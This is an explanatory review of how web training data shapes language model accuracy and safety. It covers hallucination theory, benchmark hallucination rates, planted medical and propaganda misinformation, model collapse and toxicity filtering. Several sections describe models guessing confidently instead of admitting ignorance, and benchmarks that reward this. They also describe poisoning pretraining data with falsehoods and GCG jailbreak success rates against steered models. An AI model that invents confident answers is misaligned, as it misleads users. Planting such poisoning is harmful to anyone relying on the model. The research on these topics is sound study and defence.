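The books in such a collection aren't a random sample, and a book's presence there might reflect its popularity. Jia and Nagaraj dealt with this by using the collection's uneven coverage of publication years, which makes the study a natural experiment. Their method is weaker than retraining a model, since they could not see what each developer had used. Remembering a character's name is also a narrow kind of accuracy. Still, the result agrees with what Fan and colleagues found for blocked medical sites. Leaving out one source probably reduces a model's accuracy very little on popular subjects and more on obscure ones.

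### Why models guess even when their training data is true

Adding more web pages can't cover every fact, and a base model may still answer questions about facts it hasn't learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that ordinary pretraining produces such errors even if every sentence in the corpus is true.

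Their proof compares writing true statements with the simpler task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true and half are plausible falsehoods. A model can take this test if the researcher counts a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when recognising − V/E − δ

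V is the number of acceptable answers, E is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If no pattern connects people to their birthdays, nobody can tell a stranger's correct birthday from a wrong one better than chance. The recognition error is then about 50%, and the model will almost always be wrong when it writes a stranger's birthday.

Calibration means that the model's probabilities match actual frequencies, as when it rains on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 30% chance. Here δ is the difference between how often real text and the model's own text pass the probability threshold. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if the model could lower its loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, training would usually have made that change already.

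For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the group derives a more concrete bound. Suppose the corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is then 20%, which, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next statement will concern somebody new. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the corpus, about a fifth of their questions will be about people whose birthdays the model never saw. For those, the model can only guess a date, and 364 out of 365 guesses will be wrong.

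The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of birthday statements. With N at 100 million, the two middle terms subtract about two percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only a million statements they subtract more than 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum drops below 8%. "At least 20%" is therefore a good approximation only for very large corpora.

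The errors in this example come from people who are missing from the corpus. The group also shows that an algorithm can achieve an error rate of roughly 20% by memorizing every birthday in the corpus, including those that appear only once. Real models do worse because they don't retain many of the facts that appear only once in their training data. Real corpora also contain false statements, which models can repeat.

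Two of the theorem's assumptions don't always hold. It assumes that facts are arbitrary, which is true of birthdays and dissertation titles but not of a person's native language, which a model can often infer from a name. It also assumes that questions follow the same distribution as the corpus. The error rate will be lower than the bound suggests if users mostly ask about celebrities, and much higher if they mostly ask about their neighbours.

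Other researchers have found the numbers less dependable than the general idea. Kalai and Vempala published a first version of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). According to *Innovation* (2026), one form of that bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of statements missing from it, unless there is a further assumption about how probable the missing statements are. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship on actual models and found that the coefficients varied a lot with the type of model, its capacity and the data. They therefore relied only on the qualitative relationship between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

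Adding pages that repeat known facts lowers the singleton rate, but a broad crawl also brings in obituaries, local news and staff pages that name millions of people only once. The larger corpus contains more birthdays, so a model trained on it will do better on any fixed list of people, but its error rate on the kinds of people the corpus mentions may not fall at all. Web text is also unlikely to train a model to answer "I don't know", because people seldom publish a page to say that they don't know when somebody was born.

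Calibration is the assumption that matters most for finished products. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models that fit their data well. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict web text terribly. Post-training can move a model in that direction. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

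"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that guessing survives post-training because of how developers score models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines grade each answer as right or wrong and give no points for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The paper suggests telling the model to answer only if it is more than, for example, 90% confident, and deducting nine points for a mistake. If a correct answer earns one point, an answer given with confidence p is worth p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only if p is above 0.9.

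This part of the paper is an argument about incentives, not an experiment. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which chooses what to train its models on and so has an interest in blaming the leaderboards. Recent test results show that developers can reduce guessing under the existing leaderboards.

### Knowing more and guessing less

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures knowledge and guessing separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced its test in *AA-Omniscience*. The test originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. In its announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis reported that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to hallucinate than to give a correct answer.

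The firm calculates its hallucination rate as a share of the questions that the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. These are the results from October and November 2026:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Maximum | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
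| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B (a very small model) | Not given | 8% |

The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) gives the 11% for Carbon. Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives the three lowest rates.

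A model can answer many questions correctly and still have a high hallucination rate. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rate in the table, yet only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets more questions right. Fable 5.2 answers 79% correctly at its maximum setting and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with refusals counting as zero, so Fable must get about 12% of all questions wrong. Those wrong answers are roughly 57% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate.

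LFM3-1.7B shows the opposite pattern. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, a model with 1.7 billion parameters can store only 3.4 billion bits of knowledge, so it can't know nearly as much as Fable. If it got 10% of the questions right (a guess), a rate of 8% would mean wrong answers to about 7% of all questions. It would make fewer false statements than Fable but be nearly useless as a reference. The rate can even rise as a model learns more, because the questions that a very knowledgeable model still misses are the hardest ones, and some of them may look easy.

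But a model can know a lot without guessing often. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon had the best overall result on this test when Google released it in late October, with a hallucination rate about a fifth of Astra's.

These figures are poor evidence about training data. The companies don't publish their corpora in full, and their models also differ in size, post-training and the amount of reasoning they do before answering. Carbon's rate nearly triples when a user raises the effort setting from medium to high, even though the model and its pretraining stay the same. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI's previous generation, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of that improvement came from guessing less, which a developer can achieve without adding web text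 to the training data.

An effect of web text is more likely to show up in accuracy than in safety, because accuracy reflects what a model has stored. But no accuracy leaderboard compares models that differ only in their training data.

Comparisons over time also need care. In October, the firm removed questions that were public or had become too easy, and rewrote ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models score lower on the new version, so the change from 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

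Developers' own figures are even harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% later the same day. The 2% and 51% rates for the same model are so far apart that the two tests must use very different questions or definitions.

### What retrieval adds

Retrieval helps most with the facts that models learn least reliably from pretraining. Kandpal et al. found that giving a model relevant documents while it answers makes its accuracy depend less on how many such documents were in its training data. A town council's opening hours may appear on only one page, which is too little for a model to learn them reliably but enough for a search engine to find them.

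If a model can look up a rare fact, the developer needs access to the right page when the user asks, but may not need to have trained the model on it. This weakens the case for scraping everything into a training corpus. The model's answer still depends on web text, including any errors on the page. But a developer can update or drop a source without retraining the model, and a user can check a page that the model cites.

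A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model whose training data didn't include the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get nothing useful. Broad pretraining probably helps even when the model can't recall the details, because the model only has to recognise what the question is about.

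Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess either. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models that search, and when a search finds nothing, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards an invented answer.

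## When does web text make models less accurate?

The theorem about birthdays in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* assumes that every sentence in the corpus is true. But the web contains superstitions, propaganda, viral trivia and now a good deal of model-written text. A model learns from a false page in the same way as from a true one, so the harm from false pages seems to depend less on their share of the whole corpus than on their share of the text about a given subject. Junk posts and machine-written text have also caused large drops in performance in experiments, but mostly when they made up a far larger share of the training data than they do in a filtered web corpus.

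### Popular misconceptions

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose 60% of the sentences in a corpus that begin "If you break a mirror" end with "you will have seven years of bad luck". The model minimises its loss by giving that ending a probability of 60%. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer that is likely given the training text an imitative falsehood. They reasoned that a larger model should make fewer multiplication mistakes, which come from learning too little, but produce more imitative falsehoods, because it learns the text better.

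TruthfulQA has 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, that some people would answer wrongly. In response to one of them, GPT-3 said that coughing can help stop a heart attack. The best version of GPT-3 answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

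The mirror example also shows a weakness in the score. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" or an irrelevant remark passes. Larger models gave more informative answers and so had more chances to be wrong. That can't fully explain the result, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't evade the question. The choice of questions may also have mattered. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without that check. But larger models did better on similarly worded trivia questions, so size itself wasn't the problem.

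TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Lin and colleagues designed it to target the weaknesses of one model from 2020, and its questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so later corpora may well contain them. Developers now also rely much more on post-training, which Lin and colleagues recommended over simply making models bigger. Models released soon after the test already scored higher, though still well below the human participant. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) report in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* that tuning four families of open models on false claims paired with corrections raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 12 points. Part of that gain may come from the close resemblance between these pairs and the test's questions.

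More recent evidence comes from medicine. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) describes how four instruction-tuned models, including a version of Llama 3, responded to questions about unsupported medical claims. Of their answers, 85% denied the claim and 10% supported it. All four models correctly answered that no reliable data supports chelation therapy as a treatment for cancer. For the three models with public corpora, however, a claim also seemed more likely to appear in the answers when more of the relevant documents supported it, and there were two debunked claims that none of the three denied. This is only a correlation, but it is what the mirror example would predict. Post-training apparently corrects most popular errors but does worse where the corpus strongly favors the false claim.

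Neither study compares web text with other training data. Books and newspapers also contain superstitions, so a model trained without web pages might give the same false answers about mirrors.

### False text that someone plants

A planted falsehood can be very rare in a corpus and still make up much of its text on one subject. In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack by adding AI-written medical misinformation to The Pile, a public corpus. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful medical answers, according to NYU Langone, the hospital where the lead researcher works. Popular benchmarks failed to detect the corrupted models. Carew, in a summary for physicians, puts the increase in inaccurate answers at about 5%, with a p-value of 0.038. That is fairly weak statistical evidence for such a widely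 repeated finding, and it comes from a single corpus.

The figure of 0.001% sounds alarming partly because it is a share of the whole corpus rather than of the text on the targeted subject. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, it would be 150 million tokens. Suppose genuine text about a particular vaccine makes up 0.002% of a corpus, and an attacker adds false text about that vaccine amounting to 0.001%. A third of the model's training text on that vaccine is then false. Subjects that few pages cover are the most exposed, and models already know least about them because there is so little text to learn from.

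General benchmarks miss such damage because they barely test the targeted subject. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained models on text that included false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained identical models on the same text with the true capitals. The MMLU score of one nine-billion-parameter model fell by 4.39 points after the false training and almost as far after the truthful training. The difference of 0.31 points was well within the range of chance. Comparing the corrupted model only with the original would have made the falsehoods seem responsible for a loss that nearly any further training would have caused.

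Tian and Rizoiu's experiment also shows that direct questions can exaggerate how often a model acts on a falsehood and still miss many of the errors it causes. After training on 1,000 false statements per fact, eight models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct tests. In a game, a fixed program then had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven questions of the form "Is the capital one of these four?" The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after truthful training. But its overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because a mixture of true and false answers often led it to a third city.

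The pair repeated the exercise with real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. After a model was trained on the posts, 15 of its 36 accounts of the fires included the claim about arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Most prompts did not mention arson. Some answers repeated the story without the number, so checking only for the false figure would have missed them.

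The strongest objection to these experiments is that the researchers put the false text directly into the training data. On the real web, it would first have to get past a crawler, deduplication and several filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate how much planted text gets through these steps. They concluded that attacks that plant content on other people's web pages are feasible, so filters reduce the risk but don't remove it. A quality classifier is unlikely to help much against a well-written medical falsehood.

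Developers can also check a model's answers before users see them. Alber's team built a fact-checker that compares each answer with a database of known medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. That figure is the checker's sensitivity, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the checker would block, which matters to a busy doctor.

### Propaganda in search results and in training data

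The best-known effort to influence chatbots comes from a network of pro-Kremlin websites called Pravda. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports an estimate that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, believes the network is aimed at chatbots rather than people. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions.

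An academic audit that put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok found much lower rates. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 5% and 33%. A chatbot that searches for an obscure rumour may find only the sites that started it. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) uses the term "data voids" for subjects on which a search turns up few legitimate sources.

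More recent tests have had mixed results. In 2026 NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had begun to spread within the previous nine months. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). But *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that researchers still found mainstream chatbots citing a source under European sanctions.

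These results are poor evidence about training data. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), who ran the academic audit, note in its appendix that every chatbot they tested had web search, which ran only when the model called it. A falsehood can reach an answer through search within hours. In June 2026, for example, DuckDuckGo's AI search displayed a false report that Donald Trump had died of rabies after catching it from his vice president. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, traces this partly to a Reddit forum whose members invent stories to fool AI models, and partly to the model mixing up its sources.

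There is also evidence that propaganda reaches training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports Pravda pages in Common Crawl and some signs that models have absorbed them. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of state media in training. In CulturaX, a public web corpus, 1.64% of Chinese-language documents overlapped with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, but the share reached 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

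Waight and colleagues then further trained Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, on state-coordinated news. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The team also had human raters blindly compare commercial models' answers in Chinese and English, and the raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. The training experiment makes state media a plausible cause of that pattern, though there could be others, such as differences in post-training between languages. The team measured tone, and a favourable answer isn't necessarily false.

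State-funded and state-run news makes up a small share of English web text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and its multilingual successor for such outlets, including public broadcasters like the BBC, and found that they supplied 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of those pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% to 93%. These figures imply that controlled outlets grew from about 0.14% of all English pages to about 0.18%. The larger change was that independent broadcasters nearly disappeared from the data, mostly since 2024, when many of them began to block crawlers.

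This complicates the finding that models perform almost as well without data from sites that opt out. Even if general test scores hardly change, the remaining news on a border dispute may come mainly from the governments involved. The problem is much worse in some smaller languages. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and most of those pages come from controlled outlets. More web text from independent sources would probably improve accuracy in these languages, if developers could get it.

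### Viral posts and "brain rot"

Text can also make a model worse without being false. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether trivial social media posts make a model worse at reasoning. They took a million public Twitter posts and defined junk in two ways. The first definition classes a post as junk if it is shorter than 30 tokens and has more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, and as a control if it is longer than 100 tokens and has none. The second classes a post as junk if GPT-4o-mini judged its content superficial or sensational. Human annotators agreed with its labels 76% of the time.

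The team further trained four finished assistants on up to 1.22 million tokens of these posts, then briefly instruction-tuned them. The table shows Llama 3 8B's scores on ARC, the school science test, when it reasoned step by step, and on RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text.

| Junk share of the added posts | ARC, junk by popularity and length | RULER, junk by popularity and length | ARC, junk by content | RULER, junk by content |
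|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| No posts added | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 | 93.9 |

Popular short posts lowered the ARC score the most, by 20 points. The model trained only on long, unpopular posts also lost about five points, so roughly a quarter of the decline came from training on tweets of any kind. The effect also depends on a very high share of junk. When a fifth of the posts were junk by popularity and length, the scores were almost the same as with none. When junk was defined by content, the harm disappeared once better posts made up just 20% of the mix.

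Much of the decline seems to come from a change in how the model answers rather than from lost knowledge. Its most common failure was answering without reasoning first, which is how people write tweets. When GPT-4o-mini pointed out the faults in its answers, the damaged model skipped steps about as rarely as the original, though this feedback also supplied some of the missing logic and facts. Retraining helped less. Even after ten times as much instruction tuning, the model was still 17.3 points below its original score on ARC. Text length can't explain the whole decline, because selecting junk by popularity alone lowered the ARC score more, relative to its control, than selecting by length alone.

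It's doubtful how far these results apply to pretraining. Llama 3 learned from 15 trillion tokens, about 12 million times as many as the posts contained. In pretraining, such posts would be mixed with other text, and the model would keep learning from other text after seeing them. Here they came in a block near the end, where they could overwrite what the model had learned in post-training. The control posts caused some of the same harm, and Tian and Rizoiu saw a similar loss after training on true statements. Xing and colleagues report that the effect persists with gentler training and in larger models, but they also started from finished models.

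The study is more relevant to developers who update an existing model with fresh posts, which is close to what the researchers did. For pretraining, the FineWeb and DataComp-LM experiments are much better evidence because their models were trained from scratch. Poor text did less damage in those experiments.

### Text that other models wrote

As more of the web comes from language models, new models learn partly from the output of old ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how repeating this process can cause "model collapse", in which models first lose rare facts and unusual phrasing, and later produce text that has little in common with the original data.

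Chance alone is enough to cause it. Imagine a corpus of 100 sentences, one of which states a rare fact. A perfect model of that corpus gives the fact a probability of 1%. The model then writes 100 new sentences, and the next model trains only on those. The probability that none of them states the fact is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Once the fact is missing, no later model can recover it. If it survives, there is a similar risk of losing it in the next round. The chance that it is lost is about 53% after two rounds and about 73% after five. If this continues long enough, the whole corpus will consist of copies of a single sentence, with only a 1% chance that it's the rare one. Real models also make mistakes, which later models learn.

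Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect of training language models on text generated by other models. They fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later generation on text generated by the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round, performance fell only slightly.

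However, new web pages add to the old web rather than replace it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared replacing the old text with adding to it in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, had each model write as many new stories as the original dataset held, and trained a fresh model on the result. The loss on held-out stories rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to them. In the 100-sentence example, keeping the original sentences means the rare fact may become rarer but can't disappear.

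The larger dataset accounts for some of this benefit, but not all. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried replacing the old stories with enough new ones each round to match the other method's total. The models still got worse, though more slowly. They derived the same ranking mathematically for a much simpler model that fits a straight line to noisy data. If the first model's error is 1, full replacement adds another 1 every round, so the error reaches 10 after ten rounds. With a growing but entirely synthetic dataset, round i adds 1/i, so the error reaches about 2.9 after ten rounds and keeps rising slowly. If the original data stays in, round i adds at most 1/i², and the total can never exceed π²/6, or about 1.64.

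Adding new text to old is closer to what developers do than replacing it. FineWeb, for example, still includes crawls from 2013. Models that keep their old text therefore seem unlikely to collapse as those in the 2024 experiments did. But the models used to test adding were tiny, and their "real" stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a similar test with images of faces, error rose much more slowly when the original pictures were kept, but it still rose, and details such as glasses disappeared.

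The web of 2026 is somewhere between these experiments. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of usable archived pages are still written by people. Many of the rest also contain new facts, as when someone has a chatbot tidy up notes from a council meeting. The risk to accuracy is probably greater for recent subjects. Old crawls preserve human accounts of the French Revolution, but they contain nothing about an election in 2026, and a detail that a model invents about that election could spread to other pages before the next crawl.

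To measure how machine-written pages affect accuracy, researchers could train one model on a 2026 crawl and another on the same crawl after replacing the pages that detectors flag as machine-written with the same number of tokens of human text on the same subjects. They could then compare the two models' closed-book accuracy on recent events. This would isolate the effect better than comparing models trained on a 2021 crawl and a 2026 crawl, because independent news sites were also leaving the archive in those years.

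## Does toxic or harmful web text make models less safe?

Toxic web text makes a base model write more toxic text, but it doesn't necessarily make the finished assistant less safe. In several experiments, models trained only on clean text were harder to correct afterwards, or lost their good behaviour more easily, than models trained on some harmful text. These models were small, mostly with one to two billion parameters. The largest safety gains came from harmful text that someone had rewritten, labelled or answered.

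### What toxicity filters remove

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and The Pile, partly to test toxicity filters. They used Perspective API, which scores text from 0 to 1 by how likely readers are to find it profane, insulting or threatening. They removed every document above a chosen score and trained a model on the rest. Before testing, they fine-tuned every model on the same tasks, so any consistent difference should come from pretraining.

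The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic writing, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity, which matters if a website wants to use the model as a moderator. The best at recognising it were models whose corpus had lost its *least* toxic documents. Filtering C4 also lowered scores on questions that had nothing to do with toxicity:

| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Change in average question-answering score |
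|---|---|---|
| The least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Losing the other useful things in toxic documents explains the decline better than simply having less text, which Longpre and colleagues suggest as a possible cause. In both corpora, toxic documents were much longer than average, and the quality classifier rated them higher than non-toxic ones. Books, for instance, combine well-edited prose with swearing and sex. Having less text also didn't always lower the score. Removing the least toxic 8% raised it, as the first row shows, and a quality filter that removed 9% raised it by 2.5%. These are small differences between single models, so the overall trend is more trustworthy than any one number.

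C4 used a cruder filter, which deleted every page containing any word on a public list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what this filter removed. It deleted 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, cutting the corpus from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities, presumably because it matched listed words whether people used them as insults or to describe themselves. A model trained on the remaining text may interpret some users' language less accurately.

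For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues filtered pages by their web addresses rather than their text, using a list of 4.6 million blocked domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. This keeps a medical page whose text contains a blocklisted word, though it can still remove every page on a blocked site.

### The argument for keeping some toxic text

Developers who correct a model after pretraining should care more about how well the correction works than about how toxic the base model is. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a model trained on more toxic text is easier to correct because it has a clearer internal representation of toxicity.

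Their argument starts from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j ≠ i

where v(i) is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. At 0, a developer can push the model along that direction without disturbing any other concept. At 1, pushing on one concept also pushes fully on another. If a model has rarely met toxic text, its direction for toxicity might largely coincide with the one for, say, informal speech, and suppressing the first would damage the second.

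They first tried this in a toy model that had to represent twelve features in four dimensions. When a group of features was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high. As the group became more common, its entanglement fell towards that of the other features.

They then trained versions of OLMo 1B on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ran from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Simple classifiers using the models' activations detected toxicity, on average, about one percentage point more accurately in the 25% model than in the 0% model. That difference is small, but the 25% model had more components whose activations were especially useful for detecting toxicity, and a developer would want to adjust those components.

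The table below compares the clean model with the 10% model on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean less toxic output. "Steering" means pushing the activations away from the toxic direction as the model generates text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to favour the better one in each pair.

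| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The 4chan model is clearly worse than the other model before correction, but better after any of these corrections. The DPO result is the most persuasive because developers use DPO in practice and it left the two models with almost the same loss on ordinary text (2.73 and 2.71).

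The steering results are weaker than they look because the same setting can damage one model more than the other. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss to 3.23 but the clean model's only to 2.88. It is fairer to compare settings that give the two models similar losses. With medium steering, the 4chan model has a loss of 2.85 and scores 8.2 on ToxiGen, far below the strongly steered clean model's 19.8. On RealToxicityPrompts, however, the 4chan model scores 14.3 and the clean model 13.3, so the 4chan model has no advantage there.

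Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. That difference of 15 requests could be due to chance. Without steering, the attack worked at least 80% of the time on both models.

Steering worked best when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data, and DPO worked about equally well at 10% and 15%. Both worked less well at 20% than at 10%. It would be a mistake to apply these shares to a large corpus, since 10% of 15 trillion tokens would be 1.5 trillion tokens of abuse. A model may need a certain amount of toxic text rather than a certain share, and this experiment doesn't show which. Li and colleagues say that developers should experiment to find how much toxic text works best.

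### The argument for rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, also think that simply deleting harmful text is a mistake, but they rewrite it rather than leave it unchanged. Their classifiers gave each web page a risk score from 0 to 5. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages scored 1 to 3 to put their content in context. For example, it turned a page about postcards of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The worst pages, scored 4 or 5, became dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and says why. The team then turned those dialogues into articles of "moral education".

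They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material and gave all of them the same instruction and safety training. Then they fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Harmless fine-tuning of this sort often weakens a model's refusals. The table shows the attack success rate afterwards:

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
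| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags and safer decoding | 8.4% |

The warning tag in the last row is a special token that the team scattered through harmful passages during pretraining. When the model generates text, a program compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. Adding the tag only during instruction training worked much less well, and about 30% of attacks succeeded.

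The first two rows are the closest test of whether deleting harmful pages helps, and the filtered model scored five points worse. Maini and colleagues think it never learned how to respond to harmful content. That fits Li and colleagues' theory, but a five-point difference between two models is modest evidence. The later rows add synthetic text. The refusals closely resemble post-training data, so adding them mainly tests whether it helps to start safety training earlier and do more of it.

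Maini and colleagues report that the full recipe didn't lower scores on standard tests or increase refusals of 300 harmless requests that sounded alarming, although their introduction mentions a modest effect on helpfulness. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, got a more worrying result from the released model, SafeLM. After safety training, it averaged 27.4% on academic, common-sense and mathematics questions, well below SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size. But SmolLM2 had trained on far more text, so this doesn't show that the safety data caused the gap. Maini and colleagues' own comparison is better evidence of how the safety data affects scores.

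The retest confirmed that SafeLM's refusals survive fine-tuning better. But SmolLM2's attack success rate rose by 11.6 points after fine-tuning, much less than the rise in the original experiment for the model trained on ordinary web text. Evidently, other factors besides safety text in pretraining affect how fragile a model's safety is.

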